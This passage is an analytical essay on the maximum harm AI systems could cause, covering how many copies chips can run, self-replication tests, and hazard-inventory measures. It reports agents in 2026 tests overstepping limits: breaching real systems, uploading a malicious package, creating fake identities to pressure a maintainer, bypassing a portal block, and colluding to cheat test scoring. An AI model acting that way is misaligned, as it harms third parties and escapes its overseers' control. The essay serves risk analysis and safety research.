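The case against such a limit is that AI models are easy to copy. Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, which are stored as a file. For Kimi K2.6, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download, the file is about 500 gigabytes in compressed form. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy it in under seven minutes, at almost no cost. The copies also share the same faults, as copies of ordinary software do. In the identity for software failures, nothing then seems to limit N, the number of copies, and f, the share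 of them that fail, could be close to 1.

But a file does nothing until a chip runs it.

### The count for one data centre

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI models need, and a token is a word or part of a word. The number of copies that a data centre can run at once is:

N = A × r / s

A is the number of accelerators, r is the number of tokens each accelerator writes per second, and s is the number of tokens each copy needs to write per second.

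*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides figures for r and s. It estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 generates about 400,000 tokens a second, or 5,600 per chip. Epoch AI lowered this from a theoretical 640,000 after comparing its performance model with 111 real test runs. It assumes 35 tokens a second is the slowest speed users find acceptable.

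Suppose a data centre has 100,000 of these chips, about 5 percent of the GB200s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. It could run 100,000 × 5,600 / 35 = 16 million copies.

That figure is based on every chip running this one model all the time, and on each request having 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often have to read much more text per request, which slows the chips down. Epoch AI's worldwide totals fall by 70 percent when each request has 25,000 tokens to read, and by 97.5 percent when it has 128,000. The table applies the same reductions to the example.

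| Tokens to read per request | Tokens written per chip per second | Copies on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,600 | 16 million |
| 25,000 | 1,700 | 4.8 million |
| 128,000 | 140 | 400,000 |

The best closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would lower the number of copies that can run. Agents also spend time waiting for other programs to finish, and the chips can serve other copies in the meantime, which would raise the number.

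The copies running on a rack share one set of weights. To write one token, the rack has to move all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory to its processors, but the same pass can produce the next token for hundreds of conversations. Each extra conversation of 8,000 tokens needs only about 280 megabytes more memory. In Epoch AI's theoretical model, a rack reaches its maximum output at about 870 conversations, and any beyond that slow the others down. The hardware therefore limits the total text produced per second, and the operator decides how to divide it among copies. The same data centre could run roughly 5.6 million copies at 100 tokens a second each, instead of 16 million at 35.

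### From training a model to running it

A company that has just trained a model already owns enough hardware to run many copies of it. During training, the model processes trillions of tokens in a few months. Each token takes about three times as much arithmetic as it does when the model is running, because training also works backward through the network to adjust the weights.

Suppose a cluster trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 2.3 million tokens a second. The same cluster could run the finished model at about 6.9 million tokens a second. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second and reads eight for each one it writes processes 315 tokens a second, so the cluster could run about 22,000 copies. The model's size doesn't affect this estimate, because a larger model needs more compute for training and for running in the same proportion. The estimate is rough because chips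 are often idle during text generation while data loads from memory.

Large developers have far more hardware than one training run needs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies on 6 percent of its computing power, each producing 500 words a second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 670 million tokens a second, only a fifth more than the 100,000-chip data centre generates when requests are short. A million fast copies is therefore plausible unless the models are much larger than Kimi K2.6, but it is much more doubtful that they would be superintelligent.

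The number of copies is a poor guide to how much they can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the number of tokens that AI systems process in a day with the number a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. It estimates about 7 million "digital workers", but only for tasks that AI can already do.

The largest number a developer has disclosed is much smaller. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. At the table's slowest rate, four copies per chip, they would need about 7,500 chips. Anthropic's models may well need more computing per token than Kimi K2.6, but even if they needed five times as much, the agents would occupy less than half of the example data centre.

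### Copies that start other copies

So far the count covers copies that the owner of the chips has chosen to run. A self-replicating system would start copies of itself on other people's machines, so its limit would be the number of sufficiently powerful machines it could break into.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the skills they would need to replicate themselves. Success rates on its tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI added that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate itself spontaneously.

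UK AISI's *RepliBench* separately tests the skills that replication requires, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the weights and staying on a new machine. A 60 percent success rate on such tests therefore does not mean a 60 percent chance of replicating. A model that lacks these skills probably can't replicate, but one that has them all may still fail to combine them. If replication took four steps in a row and a model managed each one 60 percent of the time, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time, though it might be able to try again.

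Palisade Research, an AI safety group in California, tested whether AI agents could hack into computers and install copies of a model on them. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that success rates rose from 6 to 81 percent within a year. The target computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Closed models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed an open model instead of copying themselves.

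Palisade also simulated copies that kept spreading and never ran out of targets. The number of copies of one model doubled about every 53 minutes, reaching 13,000 in 12 hours. That is slower than the Code Red worm, and Palisade calls it an upper limit. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, doubts that such copies would go unnoticed, because each break-in would send about 100 gigabytes across a company's network. That is about 270 million times the size of the Slammer worm.

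Smaller models would avoid much of that problem. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap consumer devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Some larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small ones to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

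One forecast is that an AI system that can copy itself would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every three days, a single copy would become a million in about two months. People would have far longer to react than they had with the Slammer worm, but there would be no central point at which to shut the copies down. The forecast depends on simplified tests and an extrapolated trend. A model small enough to run on a cheap device would also be much less capable than the best models in data centres.

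### Chips as a physical stock

The finite stock of chips limits how many copies can run of a model that needs a data centre. The GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that they could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each request contains. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 14 million to 570 million copies of Kimi K2.6.

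The chips also need electricity, and their operator can cut the power or close a customer's account, whereas a tank of chlorine can't be switched off. But in Kletz's terms these are active controls, because somebody has to notice the problem and decide to act. That decision is harder when shutting down the racks would also interrupt legitimate work for businesses and hospitals.

Shared use makes a small number of unauthorised copies easy to overlook, but a very large number would be conspicuous if chips were scarce. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold, although its demand figures are uncertain. In a shortage, a million unauthorised copies would have to take computing power from paying customers, who would notice, while a few hundred might not displace anybody.

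Cost also limits how many copies can run. At Moonshot's price of $4 per million tokens written, a copy that writes 35 tokens a second continuously costs about $12 a day, plus the charge for the text it reads. A thousand copies would cost about $12,000 a day, which many companies and criminal groups could afford, and a million would cost about $12 million. Someone using stolen computing power would not pay these charges.

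Chips and power limit N, but the limit is high and rises quickly. At growth of 3.4-fold a year, the number of possible copies doubles about every seven months, so a limit calculated today would be nearly twelve times too low in two years. More efficient models would raise the limit faster.

### When more copies do more harm

Extra copies of an AI system raise the limit on accident severity only if they have something more to damage. A hundred copies connected to one chlorine plant can reach the same stock of chlorine as a single copy, but if each copy runs a different plant, together they can reach a hundred stocks.

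Running more copies can also make harm more likely without increasing its maximum severity. Suppose that each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a protected system. If the attempts are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of a thousand copies gets in. But copies with the same weights tend to overlook the same things, and if they all miss the same flaw, the extra attempts don't help.

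Copies that work together can do things that none could do alone. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, to test their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 came into contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems.

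The attack grew out of the agents' search for ways to cheat the test's automatic scoring. METR found that together the agents reached milestones they could not have reached separately, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own task but produced information for the others. While it was active, one agent gave out about 10 percent of all assignments. METR's counts are approximate because it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it describes those AI agents as often unreliable.

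The 700 agents are less than 0.2 percent of the smallest count in the table for a single data centre, so a shortage of chips would not have prevented the attack. Shared weights did not make all the copies behave alike, since the 700 were at most a few percent of the agents OpenAI launched. But more than half of the 1,200 that had made contact joined in. The number affected depended, as in an epidemic, on which agents were in contact with each other as well as on how many were running.

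Running many copies also makes it harder for people to notice a failure and stop it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic employees use interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

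Anthropic screens every action by the agents on its main internal platform before it happens. Soni reports more than a billion screening decisions in August, or about 370 a second, a rate only software can handle. One in 47,000 decisions blocked an action. If the same program screens all 30,000 agents, a single flaw in it could let the same harmful action through from any of them.

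## What an AI system can reach through networks

An AI model, like any other program, has a reachable hazard that depends on the systems it connects to, such as a company's database or the controls of a chemical plant. The ceiling on an accident with the model is the combined harm available from every system it can affect. As a first approximation:

ceiling = H1 + H2 + H3 + …

Each H is the most harm that could come from one of the systems in reach. The sum can be too high, because two chlorine plants beside the same town could kill many of the same people, and adding their H values counts those deaths twice. The sum can also be too low, because some systems back up others. Deleting a company's database does little lasting damage if there is a backup, and deleting only the backup does none, but deleting both destroys the data permanently. An analyst has to consider what could happen to several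 systems together as well as to each one alone.

### One model in three jobs

A model that only gives advice in text cannot open a valve or delete a file, so any harm has to come through a person who acts on what it writes. A plant worker may notice that the advice is wrong, and one who follows it can release only the material they have access to. One mistaken answer will usually do little harm, but a popular service may give the same answer to a million people.

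Suppose the same model manages one company's cloud account, which holds the rented computers and storage that the company runs on. The model can delete records or shut down services on its own. The hazard includes the company's data, the services its customers depend on, and any passwords to other companies' systems.

A single company can hold sensitive data on millions of people. In 2024 MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription service, disclosed a cyberattack that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The scale of the breach eventually forced the company into administration.

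How much a model could destroy depends on its permissions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an incident in which the same failure could affect both a database and the data needed to restore it. Software engineers use the term "blast radius" for the set of resources that one faulty component can affect. Keeping the backup in an account that the agent can't access shrinks the blast radius. Jarmak points out that a warning in the agent's instructions does not, because the agent can still do everything it could before.

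Suppose an AI model operates a chemical plant with three tanks, each holding 30 tonnes of chlorine. The plant's inventory limits any chlorine release to 90 tonnes, however capable the model is.

But the model could affect how much of that inventory escapes. EPA's worst case would count only one tank, while a program that controls all the valves could open all three. Releasing 90 tonnes in the time EPA assumes for 30 would carry the cloud about 1.7 times as far, under the square-root rule for toxic gas. Mechanical interlocks that the program can't override would reduce that distance.

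The chemical plant is the most dangerous of the three settings, but the severity of its worst possible accident is the easiest to calculate, because an engineer can measure how much its tanks hold. A cloud account can't be measured this way, because a password stored in it may give access to another company's systems, which may give access to others. The plant has the same problem if its control computers are connected to the internet.

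### Why the list is hard to complete

Suppose an agent has passwords for five systems, each of those systems stores passwords for five more, and each of those stores passwords for another five. The agent's owner might list only the first five systems, but the agent can reach 155 within three steps, or fewer if some of the passwords are for the same system.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a breach that occurred while the company was testing its Mythos 5 model on a hacking exercise. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages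 to check them for malware. The package sent back the security company's credentials, which the model used to get further into that company's systems.

Anthropic notes that the model did not know this company existed when it uploaded the package. Someone listing the systems the model could reach would probably not have included the company either. Another breach occurred because the fictional target in the exercise happened to have the same name as a real company's website.

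An AI system can also reach things through people. In July 2026 an agent taking a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It could not approve the change itself, so it created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. If an agent can send messages to people who can approve payments or unlock doors, the list has to include those payments and doors.

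An agent that can write to enough people does not need to be unusually persuasive. If one person in fifty would run a file sent by a stranger, an agent that sent it to 200 people would have a 98 percent chance of getting at least one of them to run it.

Access can pass between agents too. During the same tests, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

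A more capable model can also find more routes through the same connections, so an AI system's reachable hazard can grow even when its permissions stay the same. The amount of chlorine in a plant's tank, by contrast, does not depend on the operator's skill. AISI let models use the open internet during these tests to download tools, having judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

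An AI system does not always need skill to break into a network. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into.

Taken literally, "every system it can affect" might include almost everything on the internet, since a route to any of it could exist. That would be a valid ceiling, but too high to help a forecaster. An analyst who leaves out unlikely routes has to decide which ones are too unlikely to count. Farmer objected to dividing reactor accidents into credible and incredible ones because it requires the same kind of decision.

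### Three cases from 2026

AI agents got into real systems without permission several times in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's disclosure and AISI's report both concern hacking tests. In a third case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending when a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way around the block.

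| Case | Footprint | Most serious harm found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | 3 organisations breached, 15 systems that ran a malicious package | Credentials taken, and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| AISI's tests | 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people and a public software project | None |
| Medicare portal | 1 statistics portal | Access to aggregate statistics and internal file names |

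The harm in each case was tiny compared with that of ordinary cybercrime. In 2022, for example, a breach at Medibank, Australia's largest health insurer, compromised the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers.

Anthropic found the breaches in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. These rates are not comparable, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and in most of them it may never have had a chance to reach a real target.

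AISI's 19 actions are also closer to a few separate events, because most came from one agent's sustained effort. Seventeen of the actions involved Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the five remaining models produced none.

Both sets of tests ran without some of the safeguards on the public versions of the models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

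The harm was small for different reasons in each case. The Medicare portal held little that could hurt anyone. It was separate from the system with patients' records, and the government has found no sign that the agent went beyond the portal. Keeping the statistics apart from the records limited the possible harm, just as keeping a small tank away from a large one limits the severity of an industrial accident.

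At AISI, people stopped the worst attempts, and the institute says several of them came close to succeeding. At least two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure did not notice the intrusion until Anthropic told them. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI did not notify his government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, and that the government's own systems had failed to detect it. A quick response therefore can't explain why so little went wrong in the unnoticed intrusions. The agents were looking for an answer or a hidden test file and had no instructions to cause damage.

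In Anthropic's tests, an older model, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after it had evidence that the target was real, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic hopes this reflects better behaviour in more advanced models but cautions that three incidents are too few to tell. Even if the pattern holds, a model's restraint is an active control in Kletz's terms, and it fails if the model misjudges the situation. Mythos 5 did so when it wrote in its reasoning that uploading the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

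### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this way of reasoning gives too much weight to what a model can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argue that people can prevent a highly capable system from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

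Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. On this view, companies and governments choose how much hazard an AI system can reach, much as a chemical company chooses the size of its tanks.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to choose carefully what AI systems can access. Computer security has a principle called least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access it needs for its task. Organisations also tend to test a new system on less critical work before trusting it with more. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important. Businesses also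 have a financial motive to be careful, because a poorly controlled system makes expensive mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI adoption has been very slow where safety is at stake. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Having to learn in the physical world slows AI systems further. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and feedback, but took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so companies could expand their tests only gradually.

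Narayanan and Kapoor consider nuclear power a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. An accident at a nuclear power station mainly harms people nearby, which gives their government a reason to regulate nuclear power. Public opposition also held the industry back in many countries.

They do allow for exceptions. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, and they propose avoiding such concentration of control. They also consider an agent that escapes and copies itself, but they class such catastrophes as speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero.

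### Permission and access

The incidents of 2026 conflict most with the idea that AI systems will first prove themselves in settings where mistakes matter less. Anthropic's and AISI's tests were supposed to be such settings. A chemist can test a new explosive with a few grams, so the worst laboratory accident is small. In a hacking test with an open internet connection, the agent can reach the same outside systems as it could after release, so the test does not reduce the hazard in the same way. Anthropic now accepts that an agent can be a substantial threat even in a test environment that contains nothing real.

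Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, probably rightly, that the agents in both sets of tests had more access than they needed and that least privilege would have prevented the breaches. AISI is building finer controls on internet access, and Anthropic has promised tighter monitoring and checks on its contractors. But AISI says that open access with the filters off had been common practice in such tests, so organisations with unusual expertise in AI safety had not followed least privilege. Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as both a prediction and a recommendation, and the tests count against the prediction while supporting the recommendation.

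The Medicare case is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, because the portal did block the agent. Capability differs from power only as long as such blocks work, and an agent that can get past them can turn capability into power without anybody's permission. However, the portal was an old system, and the government now wants to move its data to a better-protected one. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders find such weaknesses before attackers do.

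Hospitals were already using a sepsis detection tool from the software company Epic when its failures came to light. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why safety slows adoption, but it shows that hospitals can be less cautious than their argument requires.

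Companies are giving agents more to do. Anthropic runs tens of thousands of agents internally and is previewing a shared standard for agents that operate physical devices, starting with a group of research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. A limited trial with a safety standard is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, but it also means that some agents may soon have direct access to physical equipment.

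Part of this dispute is about facts that people can check now, such as whether an agent can get past a particular barrier and what hazard lies behind it. The three 2026 cases show that agents can get past the barriers on some ordinary websites and company systems. None involved a physical process, so they don't show whether the interlocks at a chlorine plant would stop an agent.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They cite a study which found that about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Hours of use are a sensible measure of economic impact, but we can learn little from them about how severe an accident could be. An agent that controls a plant for one hour a week can release as much chlorine as one that controls it all day. A count of the hazardous sites and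 services that agents can control would be a better guide to how fast the maximum severity of an accident is rising.

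## Ways to measure the hazard inventory of an AI system

Tonnes are a good measure of a chemical hazard for four reasons. An engineer can count them before an accident. They can be added together, even across different substances under Seveso III's summation rule. They are hard to change unnoticed, because another 30 tonnes of chlorine has to arrive by road, rail or pipe. And for a given substance, more tonnes can do more harm.

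Tonnage doesn't pass these tests perfectly. Nobody knows how much ammonium nitrate was left in the Beirut warehouse when it exploded, and deaths per tonne can vary a hundredfold. A measure for AI systems would be useful if it did about as well.

### Training compute and users

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations for training a model. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 83 billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 20 trillion tokens.

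A developer can calculate a model's training compute before release, and the figure stays the same unless somebody trains the model further. But it is only a rough guide to the model's capability and doesn't measure what the model is connected to. It also can't be usefully added across models, since ten models trained with 10^24 operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^25. And as training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from fewer operations, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold each year.

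The Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its test results, the tools it can use and the number of people registered to use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That number is closer to a measure of how widely a model is used than of its hazard inventory, since one grid operator that lets a model switch power lines exposes more to it than 10,000 hairdressers who use it to write advertisements.

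The number of copies running has a similar weakness. An operator can count the copies, but the number can change within minutes and does not show what they can access.

### Permissions and tools

A count of what an AI system is allowed to do gets closer to the hazard. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in the *Loss of Control Playbook* from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose a way to prepare for accidents in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They largely set aside the system's capabilities, because researchers don't yet understand well enough how these contribute to such accidents. They look instead at three things that the people deploying the system can control:

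- the deployment context, meaning the task and the setting, such as a power grid or an office
- affordances, meaning the resources through which the system can affect the world, such as an email account
- permissions, meaning what it may do with them, such as sending email without approval

Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action that each affordance could make possible and the harm that could follow. The result is like a survey of a chemical site that lists the tanks but not how much each one holds. Their severity scale is also rough. They plot twelve scenarios from the literature by economic impact, on axes from 0 to 100 that they call arbitrary.

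Counting permissions would not fix this. An agent with permission to read email might summarise a meeting, or it might collect password-reset links and use them to get into other accounts. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use this example to argue that fixed permissions cannot guarantee safe behaviour. They also give a proof that no program can check, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. That result limits predictions of what an agent will do, but an inventory only has to cover the actions available to it.

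Permissions also combine, so an agent that can't open the payroll may still be able to approve another agent's request to open it. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, therefore maps which agents can influence which others. One agent can influence another if their combined access spans enough of the company and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can exchange messages. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes everything that the agents it can influence are able to do.

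To measure how much of the company two actions span, Parisel uses this distance:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the company's structure of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with how sensitive the resources are. Two resources in different divisions are 0.5 to 1 apart, and two in different departments of the same division are 0.125 to 0.25 apart. Reading a file and deleting it are zero apart because both actions concern the same resource, so Parisel warns that the distance does not measure how severe an action is. It can help a company find dangerous combinations of access, but someone still has to work out what each combination could damage.

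### Expected harm, modelled on bank loans

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put quantities on that damage. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, and they describe the paper as preliminary. They start from the way banks estimate the expected loss on a loan, which is the chance that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt the bank would fail to recover, times the amount owed at that point. Their version for an AI agent is:

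expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The probability that an agent takes at least one harmful action depends on how many steps it takes before a person checks its work. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the probability over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.4 percent, it is 4.7 percent over 12 steps and 9.2 percent over 24. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the probability, although they write that it grows faster than the number of steps. Severity is the size of the harm times the share of it that nobody reverses. Blast radius is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that the action can reach.

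The blast radius includes a factor for dormant access, which is access the agent has but does not normally use. Banks make a similar adjustment for credit lines. A customer who owes $2,000 on a $10,000 line may borrow more before defaulting. If the bank assumes that the customer will draw half of the remaining $8,000, a conversion factor of 50 percent, its exposure is $6,000. Suppose that an agent works with 1,000 customer records but has an old permission to open another 99,000. With a conversion factor of 10 percent, its blast radius is 10,900 records. The worst case requires a factor of 100 percent, which gives a blast radius of 100,000 records.

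An attack on the agent can increase all three factors at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack raises the chance of a harmful action at each step from 0.4 to 18 percent, cuts the reversible share of harm from 85 to 25 percent, and multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. Over 12 steps, these changes raise expected harm about 240-fold. Multiplying the average of each factor ignores the fact that they rise together, and it gave an expected loss of $838 per session, less than half the simulated $1,775.

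An AI system's hazard inventory is its blast radius, which corresponds to the stock in a tank. Expected harm can't replace it, because an enormous loss adds little to expected harm if it is improbable enough. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has an expected loss of $1,000, the same as an agent certain to lose $1,000.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that a company can determine this reach from an agent's configuration before anything goes wrong. That works for a payment limit or a known database, but it would not have worked in Anthropic's hacking tests, where a model broke into a company it had not known existed.

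They also keep each type of harm separate, because there is no defensible exchange rate between dollars and exposed customer records. The money and records within a system's reach can therefore only be totaled separately, and each total rises with the possible harm. These totals are easier to change than a stock of chlorine, because an administrator can raise a payment limit in seconds.

### Harm that nobody can undo

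A bank can hold capital against bad loans because later income can make good a loss of money. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing comparable works for harm that is irreversible, such as the theft of secret data or a payment that nobody can recall. They measure the danger by expected shortfall, which here means the average loss in the worst 1 percent of sessions. If an agent has a chance p of causing an irreversible loss of at least θ in a session, and p is below 1 percent, then:

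expected shortfall ≥ θ × p / 0.01

In the paper's example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59 percent, so the expected shortfall is at least about $30,000. The company's limit is $2,500. Under the paper's assumptions, neither more review nor a greater ability to reverse mistakes can bring the shortfall below that limit, so the company has to make the action impossible for the agent.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers cannot stop the irreversible action before it happens. Nagaraj and Lee accept that the minimum would fall in proportion to the share of these actions that reviewers could stop. If reviewers stopped 90 percent, the minimum would be about $3,000, still above the limit. If they stopped 95 percent, it would be about $1,500, and the formula would no longer rule out relying on review.

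Nagaraj and Lee chose all of the parameters to illustrate how the model behaves, and they warn against reading them as estimates for any real system. They call finding realistic values the central open problem, partly because attackers change their methods, which makes past frequencies unreliable. An inventory could separate reversible from irreversible harm without those values, for example by listing files with a separate backup on one line and data that a thief could publish on another.

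### Losses that share a cause

The ceiling for a group of agents is the sum of what each can reach, less any overlaps. An accident is more likely to come close to that ceiling if the agents fail together. Nagaraj and Lee simulated the reserve a company would need per agent to cover recoverable financial losses 99 percent of the time. The reserve was $2,245 for a single agent. In a group of 256 agents that failed independently, it fell to $153 per agent, because few of them had large losses at the same time. When the 256 agents shared a model, it was $782 per agent, about five times as much.

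Using different models would not necessarily solve the problem. Nagaraj and Lee find that agents with different models can still fail together if they follow each other more closely under stress.

Insurers call this problem accumulation, meaning that one event can lead to claims on many policies at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three AI model providers. They advise insurers to track their exposure to advanced AI across all their policies and to commission scenarios of AI catastrophes. For now, they also advise excluding uninsurable accumulated losses, such as those from a failure at a model provider.

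An insurer would worry because one model provider's failure could lead to claims on many policies at once. Suppose the insurer has sold 10,000 policies that each pay up to $1 million, and its customers choose providers in the same proportions as the market. If three providers have 80 percent of the market between them, the largest has at least about 27 percent. A failure at that provider could lead to claims on about 2,700 policies, for up to $2.7 billion. This total is easy to calculate and limits what the insurer would pay, but it doesn't limit the harm, because someone else bears any loss above the policy limits.

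Many insurers could not yet do this calculation. Trout and colleagues say that most of the risk from AI agents sits in "silent coverage", meaning older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes that don't mention AI or include its risk in the premium. An insurer may not know which customers with these policies use AI agents, or whose models those agents run on.

The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and other authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the insurance broker Aon. These companies could profit from greater demand for AI insurance. The authors also include academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and not every author endorses every claim. The commercial interest matters most for the report's forecast that cover in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030, and less for its advice to track shared providers, which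 would make sense even for an insurer that sold no new AI cover.

Trout and colleagues also say that the upper limit on the severity of AI incidents appears to be rising, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. These examples are weak evidence about the limit, because the severity of the worst incident on record can never fall.

### If an adversary held the controls

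Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, propose imagining that a hostile person has taken over an AI component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. The analyst repeats this for each thing the component can affect. They treat the result as an upper limit on the harm from an accident, because most accidents involve no malice and so will nearly always do less harm.

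Williams and Yampolskiy's example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows how such a cap can fail. They estimated that an adversary could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage, by knocking over furniture or driving the robot down the stairs. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. An accident without an adversary had exceeded their maximum. They write that the accident happened after their estimate, but the news report they cite dates from 2015, six years before their paper. A search of past accidents might have corrected the figure.

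Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that the maximum is very hard to predict. If an AI component controls the cooling of a nuclear reactor, one analyst might expect a failure to stop production for only a day because there is a backup. Another might assume that the backup also fails and the core is lost, and a third that the containment fails too and the accident harms millions of people. An inventory ignores safeguards like the backup and containment, so the third answer is right, although analysts are most likely to dismiss it as implausible.

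The choice of a human adversary has become harder to justify since 2021. Williams and Yampolskiy chose one because the true worst case would be extremely unlikely or require superhuman skill. They also wrote that AI systems could do harm only with the power people put directly in their control. In 2026 several agents got into systems that nobody had given them access to. Trout and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An imagined human adversary without such a tool could miss routes that the AI system itself would find.

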